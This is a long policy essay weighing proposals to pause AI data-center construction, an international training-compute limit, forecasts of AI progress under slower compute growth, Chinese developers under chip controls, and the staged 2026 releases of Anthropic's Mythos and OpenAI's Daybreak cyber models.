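Leicht also thinks it is fortunate that several private companies lead the field, rather than a government or a monopolist. They compete for staff and must make products people want, and he credits competition with some improvements in child safety and energy use. His critics see that competition as the cause of the race. The events of September support the critics on the loss of control over AI. Jackson found users promising to switch to Anthropic after OpenAI's delay, and he expects trailing companies such as Google and Meta to have an even stronger incentive to release models without enough care. Outsiders can also see problems with child safety and energy use, but customers can't reward a company for preventing a failure inside its laboratory that they never hear about.

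Liberal democracies control most of the supply chain for frontier AI, and Leicht counts this as a third advantage because it gives voters some power over the technology. Supporters of a pause answer that it doesn't matter who wins a race that ends in human extinction. Whether they are right depends on the odds of solving alignment in time. The better someone thinks those odds are, the more reason they have to care who leads. Democracies' control of the supply chain could also justify acting soon. Scher and colleagues warn that AI hardware will spread and supply bottlenecks will loosen the longer governments wait, which would leave democracies with less power to impose a pause.

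These points stem from a disagreement about whether a pause would gain time, as Leicht's critics expect, or replace present conditions with unknown and probably worse ones, as Leicht expects. Much depends on which developers are still in business afterward. If investors abandoned today's developers, others might start again with methods that need less hardware and are harder to monitor, perhaps under a government's direction. A pause of known length that left existing data centers earning money would reduce this risk. But a known end date would also encourage chipmakers to keep producing, which would bring back the overhang.

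People on both sides use the idea of a race. In one version, fast building provokes rivals. If the United States doubles its construction, China may fear falling behind and build faster too. Both then have more compute and less time, and neither has gained on the other. Scher and colleagues describe developers as caught in this kind of collective action problem, and they mention that Elon Musk has said he takes part because he believes the race would go on without him.

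The opposite argument is that a secure lead allows the leader to be careful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. American developers could in principle spend most of that time on safety and still be first. Building data centers faster lengthens the lead only if rivals do not fully match the increase. If it added four months and China's response removed three, the United States would gain one month for caution, but both countries would develop their models sooner.

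The leader also has to use its lead for caution, and there is little sign of that at the national level. According to Condon, Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. A national lead also doesn't protect American companies from each other. OpenAI could be a year ahead of every Chinese developer and still lose customers to Anthropic if it paused. The argument for a secure lead is therefore much stronger with a rule that binds all the leading companies.

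On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on such a rule. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. OpenAI argues that cautious companies fall behind without a shared rule, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

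The proposal would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A year earlier, in *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI had suggested that safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as systems came closer to improving themselves.

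### The politics of a pause

Leicht argues that a pause unites the left and right flanks of American politics, and that such alliances seldom produce laws. Sanders and Hawley have agreed before, for instance on capping credit card interest, with little success in Congress. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the moratorium within hours of its introduction. Radicals sometimes help a cause by making a milder version look reasonable, but Leicht saw no moderates proposing a milder pause.

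Leicht's critics reply that he treats a fast-changing political climate as fixed, and that a law's chance of passing has no bearing on whether it would solve the problem. Events since the spring partly support them. Hawley now calls for a moratorium, and the Democrats have won both chambers. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, roughly the milder version that Leicht found missing. It is hard to credit the pause campaign with these calls, since OpenAI attributes its caution to incidents and test results at the company. The bill still has no realistic way past a presidential veto, so Leicht's prediction about legislation stands for now.

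Leicht also warns that a compromise could be worse than no pause at all. In a coalition worried about jobs, electricity bills and corporate power, people who fear catastrophe have the least influence. He expects them to lose the provisions they need most, such as an export ban or limits on what companies develop internally. Chips, money and talent would then move to other countries, perhaps beyond the reach of any democracy. Critics answer that the bill already contains an export ban, that national security officials would oppose a purely American pause, and that even an incomplete slowdown has some value.

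Leicht knows about the export ban but doubts that it could stop supply chains from moving over time. His prediction about internal development already fits the bill, whose safety review starts when a product is released. OpenAI's own safeguards start earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, begins with containing models during research. On this point, Leicht seems to be right about what such a coalition writes into law. It is less clear whether the result would be worse than nothing. Most AI compute is in the United States, and replacing it elsewhere would probably take years, during which an American halt would still slow AI. The greater danger comes afterward, if the new leaders are less careful than the old ones.

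Instead of a pause, Leicht proposes starting with transparency rules, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Independent auditors would then check whether companies keep their promises, and narrowly targeted laws would fix any problems the audits found. His critics ask what happens if an audit finds that a model is too dangerous to exist, and Leicht does not say. The question matters because the decision may be left to the company. When OpenAI's tests found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, the company chose to act on the result. Jackson thinks it made the right decision but objects that a private company made it. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Leicht's targeted laws could include such a power, but without it, his plan still relies on companies to act voluntarily on the auditors' findings.

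### An international limit on training compute

Leicht and many supporters of a pause agree that it would have to be international. Scher and colleagues have drafted a detailed agreement. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The agreement would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades.

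Its main limit is on the total number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model with that much computation. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's Abilene site running at its full theoretical speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over eight minutes.

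To enforce this, governments would have to find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory onward. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to reach the upper threshold. In larger data centers, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The inspectors would need physical access at first, and might later rely partly on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips.

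A limit on compute alone would weaken as methods improved. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, after four years it is 1/81 of what it was. A run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, close to the lower threshold, could then match what takes 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and that governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan, but without it governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

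Under the proposal, countries that gave up independent frontier development would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They could keep today's models and develop specialized ones, for example for self-driving cars. This could appeal to Germany or Japan, because no one could pull further ahead of them and more chips would be free for inference. But the proposal's main text does not specify how much compute a country would get or who would guarantee it. Countries that refused to join could face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition might go further to disrupt a project that threatened to create superintelligence. A government that worries about depending on Washington for its AI would still depend on Washington, and also on Beijing.

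Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar bargain. Countries that signed would get technical support in managing their AI systems, while export controls would restrict other countries' access to the best hardware. Chips would send usage data directly to an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could lower the limit as methods improved.

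Leicht objects that a single country that stayed out of the agreement could attract the whole industry, and that the United States lacks the influence over its allies and China to prevent this. He probably exaggerates the danger from a single small country, which would still need chips from a handful of manufacturers in countries that had joined. But a large country outside the agreement, or several countries acting together, could build their own chip supply over time. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere to hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They also concede that there is no political will for the full plan yet, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Trump and Xi Jinping took a small step of this kind in September 2026, when they agreed to share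 information on AI dangers.

Another objection is that the chips would still exist, so a government that broke the agreement could start a large training run quickly and leave the others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give the others a decade or more of warning, but people would then lose the use of AI that the agreement promises to preserve. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time and rely on inspections and enforcement.

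Their plan also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave in use. They wrote in November 2025 that if running an existing model could already cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Nine months later, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. An agreement signed now might have to restrict who can run the most capable existing models, which would give member countries less access than the draft offers.

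## Forecasts of AI progress if compute grows more slowly

The safety case for slower construction depends on how long it would delay AI. In the invented example above, a one-year halt delayed AI by anything from nothing to a full year. Researchers have tried to estimate the delay from real data, and they broadly agree on how fast compute has grown. But the size of the delay depends mainly on whether developers also need more compute to find better methods, and researchers disagree about that.

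### A forecast based on the length of tasks

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures progress by an agent's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. At that rate, AI would reach tasks that take a person a month in about 2029, after eight more doublings.

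Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The methods improve according to this equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A higher β means that good ideas run out faster, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. Since experiments are the only input, methods can improve at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing. Compute and time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which leads to a simple formula:

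future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth is measured here on a logarithmic scale, so halving the growth rate makes each doubling take twice as long. At OpenAI, the company with the best available data, compute for research and training doubled about every seven months, nearly the same rate as the time horizon.

If today's best agents can do 20-hour tasks and task length doubles every seven months, agents will be able to do month-long tasks (160 working hours) after three doublings, or 21 months. If compute took twice as long to double, growing about 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, each doubling in task length would take 14 months. The three doublings would then take 42 months, a delay of 21 months. A slowdown that starts later gains less time. If agents could already do 80-hour tasks when it began, the delay would be only seven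 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that level later and more of the progress toward it happens while compute is growing slowly.

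One check of the forecasting model compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share the same methods. The horizon rose with training compute roughly as expected, but it leveled off somewhat among the largest models. If that reflects a real decline in what extra compute achieves, the delays would be longer, but two families are too few to tell.

At first, developers could offset part of a slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips or serving fewer customers. A company that doubled its research compute this way would gain the equivalent of seven months' growth at the old rate.

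### Whether better methods need more compute

Estimates from the study by Whitfill and colleagues imply that about half of the growth in time horizon came directly from training compute and half from better methods. If methods kept improving at the same pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about a quarter. The table applies this to the step from 20-hour to month-long tasks.

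| What drives better methods, if compute growth halves | Fall in horizon growth | Time to month-long tasks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments alone | 50% | 42 months | 21 months |
| Compute for experiments and research staff | 45% | 38 months | 17 months |
| Neither; methods improve at the old pace | 26% | 28 months | 7 months |

The delay from a one-year halt depends on the same assumption. In the earlier example, stopping construction and chip production for a year left a delay of 4.6 months, because methods kept improving at full speed. If improving methods depends on experiments, as in the equation, methods fall behind too, and after building resumes the delay gradually approaches 12 months.

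Some evidence suggests that better methods depend on scale. An earlier study found that they made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of these innovations on small models and found that together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from changes that help more as models grow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Developers who could not train larger models would miss gains of this kind. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the study covers pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, while much recent progress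 in mathematics and coding comes from later phases.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when prices change. Adding researchers can largely compensate for a lack of compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, researchers increasingly have to wait for compute.

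Whitfill and Wu reached two opposite answers using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But a realistic experiment also needs more compute as frontier models grow. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute, the elasticity was about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data are too poor to choose between the two answers. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and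 development compute in 2024.

Forecasters often compromise by giving some weight to both compute and labor as inputs to AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses educated guesses for these weights, with compute between 65% and 88% and labor making up the rest. In this model, a developer with half the compute and the same staff would do about 30% to 46% less research.

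METR's model also uses values of β between 0.3 and 1, which give a rough idea of how a permanent halt in compute growth would affect progress. If the compute for experiments stayed fixed and nothing else improved research, methods would become (1 + βgt)^(1/β) times as efficient after t years, where g is their initial growth rate. Starting from the 3.5-fold annual improvement that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, methods would be 7 to 34 times as efficient after five years, compared with about 500 times if the old pace continued.

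### If AI does the research

That calculation leaves out the feedback described earlier, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors by doing the research. A developer could start this feedback without buying more chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one frontier developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI reached that level at about today's running costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this use of compute but leaves out experiments.

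The result depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe this with r, the return to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress on existing hardware would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A halt in construction shortly before that point would gain very little time.

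Compute for experiments could be such a bottleneck. The limited data suggest that progress would not take off in this way if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in a very large model, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

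AI progress does not seem to be sustaining its own acceleration yet. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it could, with no growth in staff or compute, if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, but it has been rising. For now, slower growth in compute would probably still slow progress substantially. That may change once AI does most of the research, so the case for slowing construction is stronger before that point.

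### Improvements that need few chips

Some supporters of a moratorium concede that it would not affect a large part of AI progress. Programmers could still improve the software that lets a model use files and tools, write better instructions for particular jobs, and add automatic checks that catch wrong answers. Much of this work consists of text and ordinary code, which building inspections could not detect. These changes could make a model much more useful, and also more dangerous, even if the model itself had stopped improving.

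If a reliable automatic test can recognize a correct result, an AI agent can succeed more often by making several attempts at a task, without anyone training a new model. Suppose the agent completes a task half the time. If attempts succeed or fail independently, two attempts raise the success rate to 75%, and four raise it to 94%. However, four attempts can use four times as much compute, so when compute is scarce, a company can do this for its most valuable tasks but not for every user.

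Improvements that need little compute can also run into limits elsewhere in the system. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as getting more out of an existing model, but they warn that this may produce only a temporary spurt of progress. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency. Further gains then have to come from improving the other process, and that may require larger experiments.

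Whitfill and colleagues do not model agent software separately. If improving it takes few experiments, their formula overstates the delay, and the actual delay would be closer to the one in the last row of the table. Even in that row, slower compute growth causes a seven-month delay, because training compute contributes directly to what models can do. The supporters are therefore right that a moratorium would not stop AI progress, but this does not show that it would gain little time, since nobody has measured how far improvements that need few experiments can go without better models.

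### Chinese developers under American chip controls

Chinese developers are the best real-world example of AI development with restricted compute, because American export controls have kept them short of advanced chips. They have still stayed fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its capabilities index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between 4 and 14 months. The leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are now Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models in early 2026.

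Other measures make the gap look smaller. According to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the top American model only 2.7% ahead in scores, though a gap that small can still take months to close. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on an independent index. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published.

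The gap may now be widening. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A reasonable estimate for the end of 2026 is therefore four to nine months, which is short given how few chips Chinese developers have. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, a difference equal to about two years of growth if compute grows 2.6-fold a year. If a country's models depended only on its own compute, China should be about two years behind.

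The comparison is rough, because American compute is divided among several developers and serves many more customers. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. But some of the difference probably comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Seth (2026) reported in July, in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, that Anthropic blamed unauthorized distillation when it called for tighter export controls. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so it has an interest in this explanation. American agencies later accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) cites analysts who said distillation was not the only explanation, and she also credits the companies' efficiency. None of this evidence shows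 how many months of the gap distillation has closed.

A crackdown on distillation has coincided with tighter limits on chips, so if Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That would be a large effect, but it is the company's own expectation about a loss that has not fully happened.

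China's experience cannot show what would happen if the whole world built more slowly, because Chinese developers have been following a frontier that others kept advancing with far more compute. They could learn from American models and published research without running all the failed experiments behind them. In a worldwide slowdown, those models would also arrive later. If only the United States stopped, Chinese developers might reach today's frontier within months, but they would then have to advance it themselves, and it is unknown how fast they could do that with their own chips.

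### The forecasts and the results of 2026

AI progress in 2026 has made some of the dates in these forecasts outdated. Whitfill and colleagues' trend line reaches month-long tasks in 2029, even if compute growth doesn't slow. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They also report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that one of its forecasters had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He expects that by then an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

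On the capabilities index, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best open-weight models were eight points behind in early 2026, which would be about seven months of frontier progress at that rate. They were only four months behind, so on this measure too, the frontier had probably been rising faster than its longer trend.

Compute growth has not slowed as expected either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Each tenfold increase in compute would add about a year to a project's lead time, so a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. But in October 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the computing power of chips sold was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If growth does slow, a moratorium will cause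 less delay than it would during a fast buildout.

The 2026 results are consistent with Whitfill and colleagues' link between compute and progress, because progress was fast while compute was also growing fast, and the slowdown in their forecast starts only around 2028. The earlier dates do leave less time for a slowdown to take effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes 24 months, so a stop to new approvals today would reduce compute mainly from late 2028. Some forecasters expect AI to have taken over much of AI research before then. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would have an effect sooner, because it would also stop work on half-built sites.

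## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had a better model ready, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to put it on general sale. The model was so good at programming that it could find flaws in other people's software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations first so that they could repair their systems. Most other companies and governments had to wait, some for months, and people soon disagreed about whether Anthropic had restricted the model because it was dangerous or because the company lacked chips.

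### The first users

News of the model leaked in late March. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic described it in a draft announcement as not yet ready for general release. Anthropic also called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning*. Cost was therefore a reason for a slow release from the beginning, alongside the danger of cyberattacks.

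In early April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to let defenders use Mythos before attackers had anything like it. Mythos had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which software makers do not know about and so have had no time to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, all based in the United States. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services run much of the world's cloud computing, Nvidia and Broadcom design chips, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software. The others are Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement does not name them. Access cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million per organization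 if the roughly 50 participants shared them equally.

Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the first list included no company or government from outside the United States, which is true of the named partners. By mid-May, the only foreign users were "a handful of European partners", according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*.

The delay particularly worried banks, which depend on a lot of old software. JPMorganChase and Bank of America were in the program from the start, and other American banks soon joined. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported on April 16 that British financial institutions would be next. Ten days later, British and other European banks were still waiting while Anthropic did security checks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Joachim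 Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse.

### The White House's objection

In late April, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies and organizations, and the White House objected. An administration official confirmed the objection to Lowenkron and Anderson for *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The article cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report that officials objected because they worried about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without impairing the government's own use of the model.

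The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarizes the second reason, which came from the Journal's unnamed sources. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to provide more. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, was already using Mythos.

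Anthropic denied the shortage. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Compute is not a constraint". The company had an interest in saying this because it wanted approval for its plan, and the draft from March suggests that the model was costly to run. But the security worry is better documented. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release, a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos without permission. A month after the objection, the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* reported that officials had rejected the plan "citing security concerns". The article did not mention compute, and it reported that the European Union would probably need the American government's approval to get access.

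More chips would have addressed the fear that new users would crowd out the NSA, but they would not have made it safer to give the model to another 70 organizations.

### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI soon restricted a model of its own. On May 7, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The model became the top level of a cybersecurity program called Daybreak. At the lowest level, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack on a known flaw. Security staff who have proved their identity get a version that will write one to check whether a repair works. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also carry out the attack on a live system that the user has permission to test.

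Leicht treats Daybreak as proof that Anthropic's caution was not an isolated case, but OpenAI's program was much more open. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* reports that the program already had thousands of trusted users, and anyone could buy the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI said the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than the ordinary model, only more permissive about risky work.

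That difference can still matter a great deal to a defender. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared two later models on requests for advanced attack techniques. The restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests, while the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. The restricted models also became more capable. An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, released in June, turned 39.5% of the known flaws in one test into working attacks, compared with about 26% for GPT-5.5. A country that can buy a frontier model may therefore still lack the version its security agencies need.

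### Wider access abroad

Japan was among the first countries to benefit when access widened. Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026) cites a Japanese newspaper, the Nikkei, which said US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had probably told the country's three largest banks, at a meeting in Japan on May 12, about Anthropic's decision to give them access.

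On June 2, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. These included Japan's government and several of its financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of the program's partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. A Japanese bank could therefore get access before most American companies if it met Anthropic's security requirements.

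A week later, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes Fable as a version of Mythos with safety guardrails. An American export-control order interrupted access to both models in mid-June, but Fable was available worldwide again from July 1.

These releases make it unlikely that compute was the main obstacle for long. The White House had objected to 70 more users in late April, yet by early June Anthropic could serve 150 more and then the general public. It may have obtained more chips or reduced the compute the model needs. But the unrestricted version is still hard to get, and compute cannot explain why. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal site mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, so both should need about the same compute per answer. Anyone can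 buy Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.1 went only to a small set of vetted organizations.

Security and politics also seem to have delayed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The two sides then had to agree on how Europe would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) did not confirm until September 10 that ENISA had Mythos 5, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that the agency did not have the newer 5.1.

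ENISA had waited five months for Mythos since Anthropic first announced it. The agency got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. One agency's tests use very little of a developer's capacity, so a shortage of compute is a poor explanation for the wait. OpenAI had already formed access partnerships with ENISA, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea by June 22, according to its *Daybreak* (2026).

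### Why Leicht expects access to stay scarce

In *Cut Off*, which he wrote in response to the first restrictions, Leicht argues that they will last because of security, compute and the American government.

Developers restrict access for security reasons, partly because customers may misuse a model. A company with a model that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons gives it to defenders first, then to trusted customers, and perhaps to the public only after a better model exists. Developers also want to stop rivals from copying a model's abilities through distillation. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation. If a rival can copy a model's abilities within six months, the developer has only that long to earn back its research costs. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity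 checks, narrower default access and conditions that depend on a customer's country.

Developers could restrict access more widely to prevent distillation than to prevent misuse. A developer can reduce misuse by blocking dangerous requests and answering the rest, as Anthropic does with Fable. But someone can distill a model from harmless answers about mathematics or programming, so a developer worried about copying has to look at who is buying access and how much, even if the model cannot help anyone attack a computer.

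Compute restricts access because chips serving one customer are unavailable to another. Leicht expects American buyers to come first when there is too little for everyone. Members of Congress have considered giving American companies the first right to buy American chips, and he thinks the government might do the same for the output of American models. If the government leaves access to the market, the customers who earn the most from AI will outbid the others. He doubts that these will be European companies, which he thinks are less able to turn AI into software revenue, or governments unused to paying millions for AI subscriptions.

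The third cause is the American government's own interests. The NSA, for instance, might want to exploit the software flaws a new model can find before other countries fix them. Once officials control access for security reasons, they can use that control for other purposes. Leicht notes that the Trump administration often links unrelated issues in negotiations, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence in a trade dispute. A country could therefore meet every security requirement and still lose access because of a disagreement over tariffs.

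Each cause makes the others worse. A developer that is short of chips has to turn some customers away, and the easiest to refuse are foreign ones who need security checks and perhaps the US government's approval. Security worries give the government a say in who gets a model, and the government can then reserve scarce compute for itself or for American companies.

Leicht expects future models to reach people in stages. American security agencies would get each model first, then trusted defenders, most of them American, and then companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would use limited products such as chatbots. After a few months the model would be available to all, but many people could not afford enough of it to use it well, and by then the next model would be going through the same stages.

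Some of this has happened. An executive order of June 2 asked developers to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. But the public has not had to wait for each model to become outdated. Fable 5 went on general sale two months after the Mythos announcement, and Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. So far the lasting restrictions have applied to versions with weaker safeguards, and Leicht expected broader ones.

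### The compute shortage and falling prices

Leicht is right that compute was scarce in 2026. Anthropic limited usage, OpenAI halted new $200 subscriptions, and the rent for old H100 chips rose. CEPA, a think tank on relations between the United States and Europe, estimates that demand for AI compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than efficiency has improved. It also reports that TSMC was still warning of tight capacity while spending near the top of its planned range of $52 billion to $56 billion on new plants and equipment.

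According to Leicht, Anthropic was so short of chips that it looked for capacity at less busy data centers, including one that belonged to its rival xAI. Anthropic's willingness to pay a competitor supports this account, but the deal also shows that the shortage was uneven, since xAI had chips to spare. Developers can relieve a shortage for a time by moving work to underused data centers, without new construction.

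Leicht disagrees with the many people who hope that falling prices will solve the problem. He says Mythos-level AI may cost very little in 2027, but he expects its successor to cost more than Mythos did, because the price of the best available AI has been rising for years.

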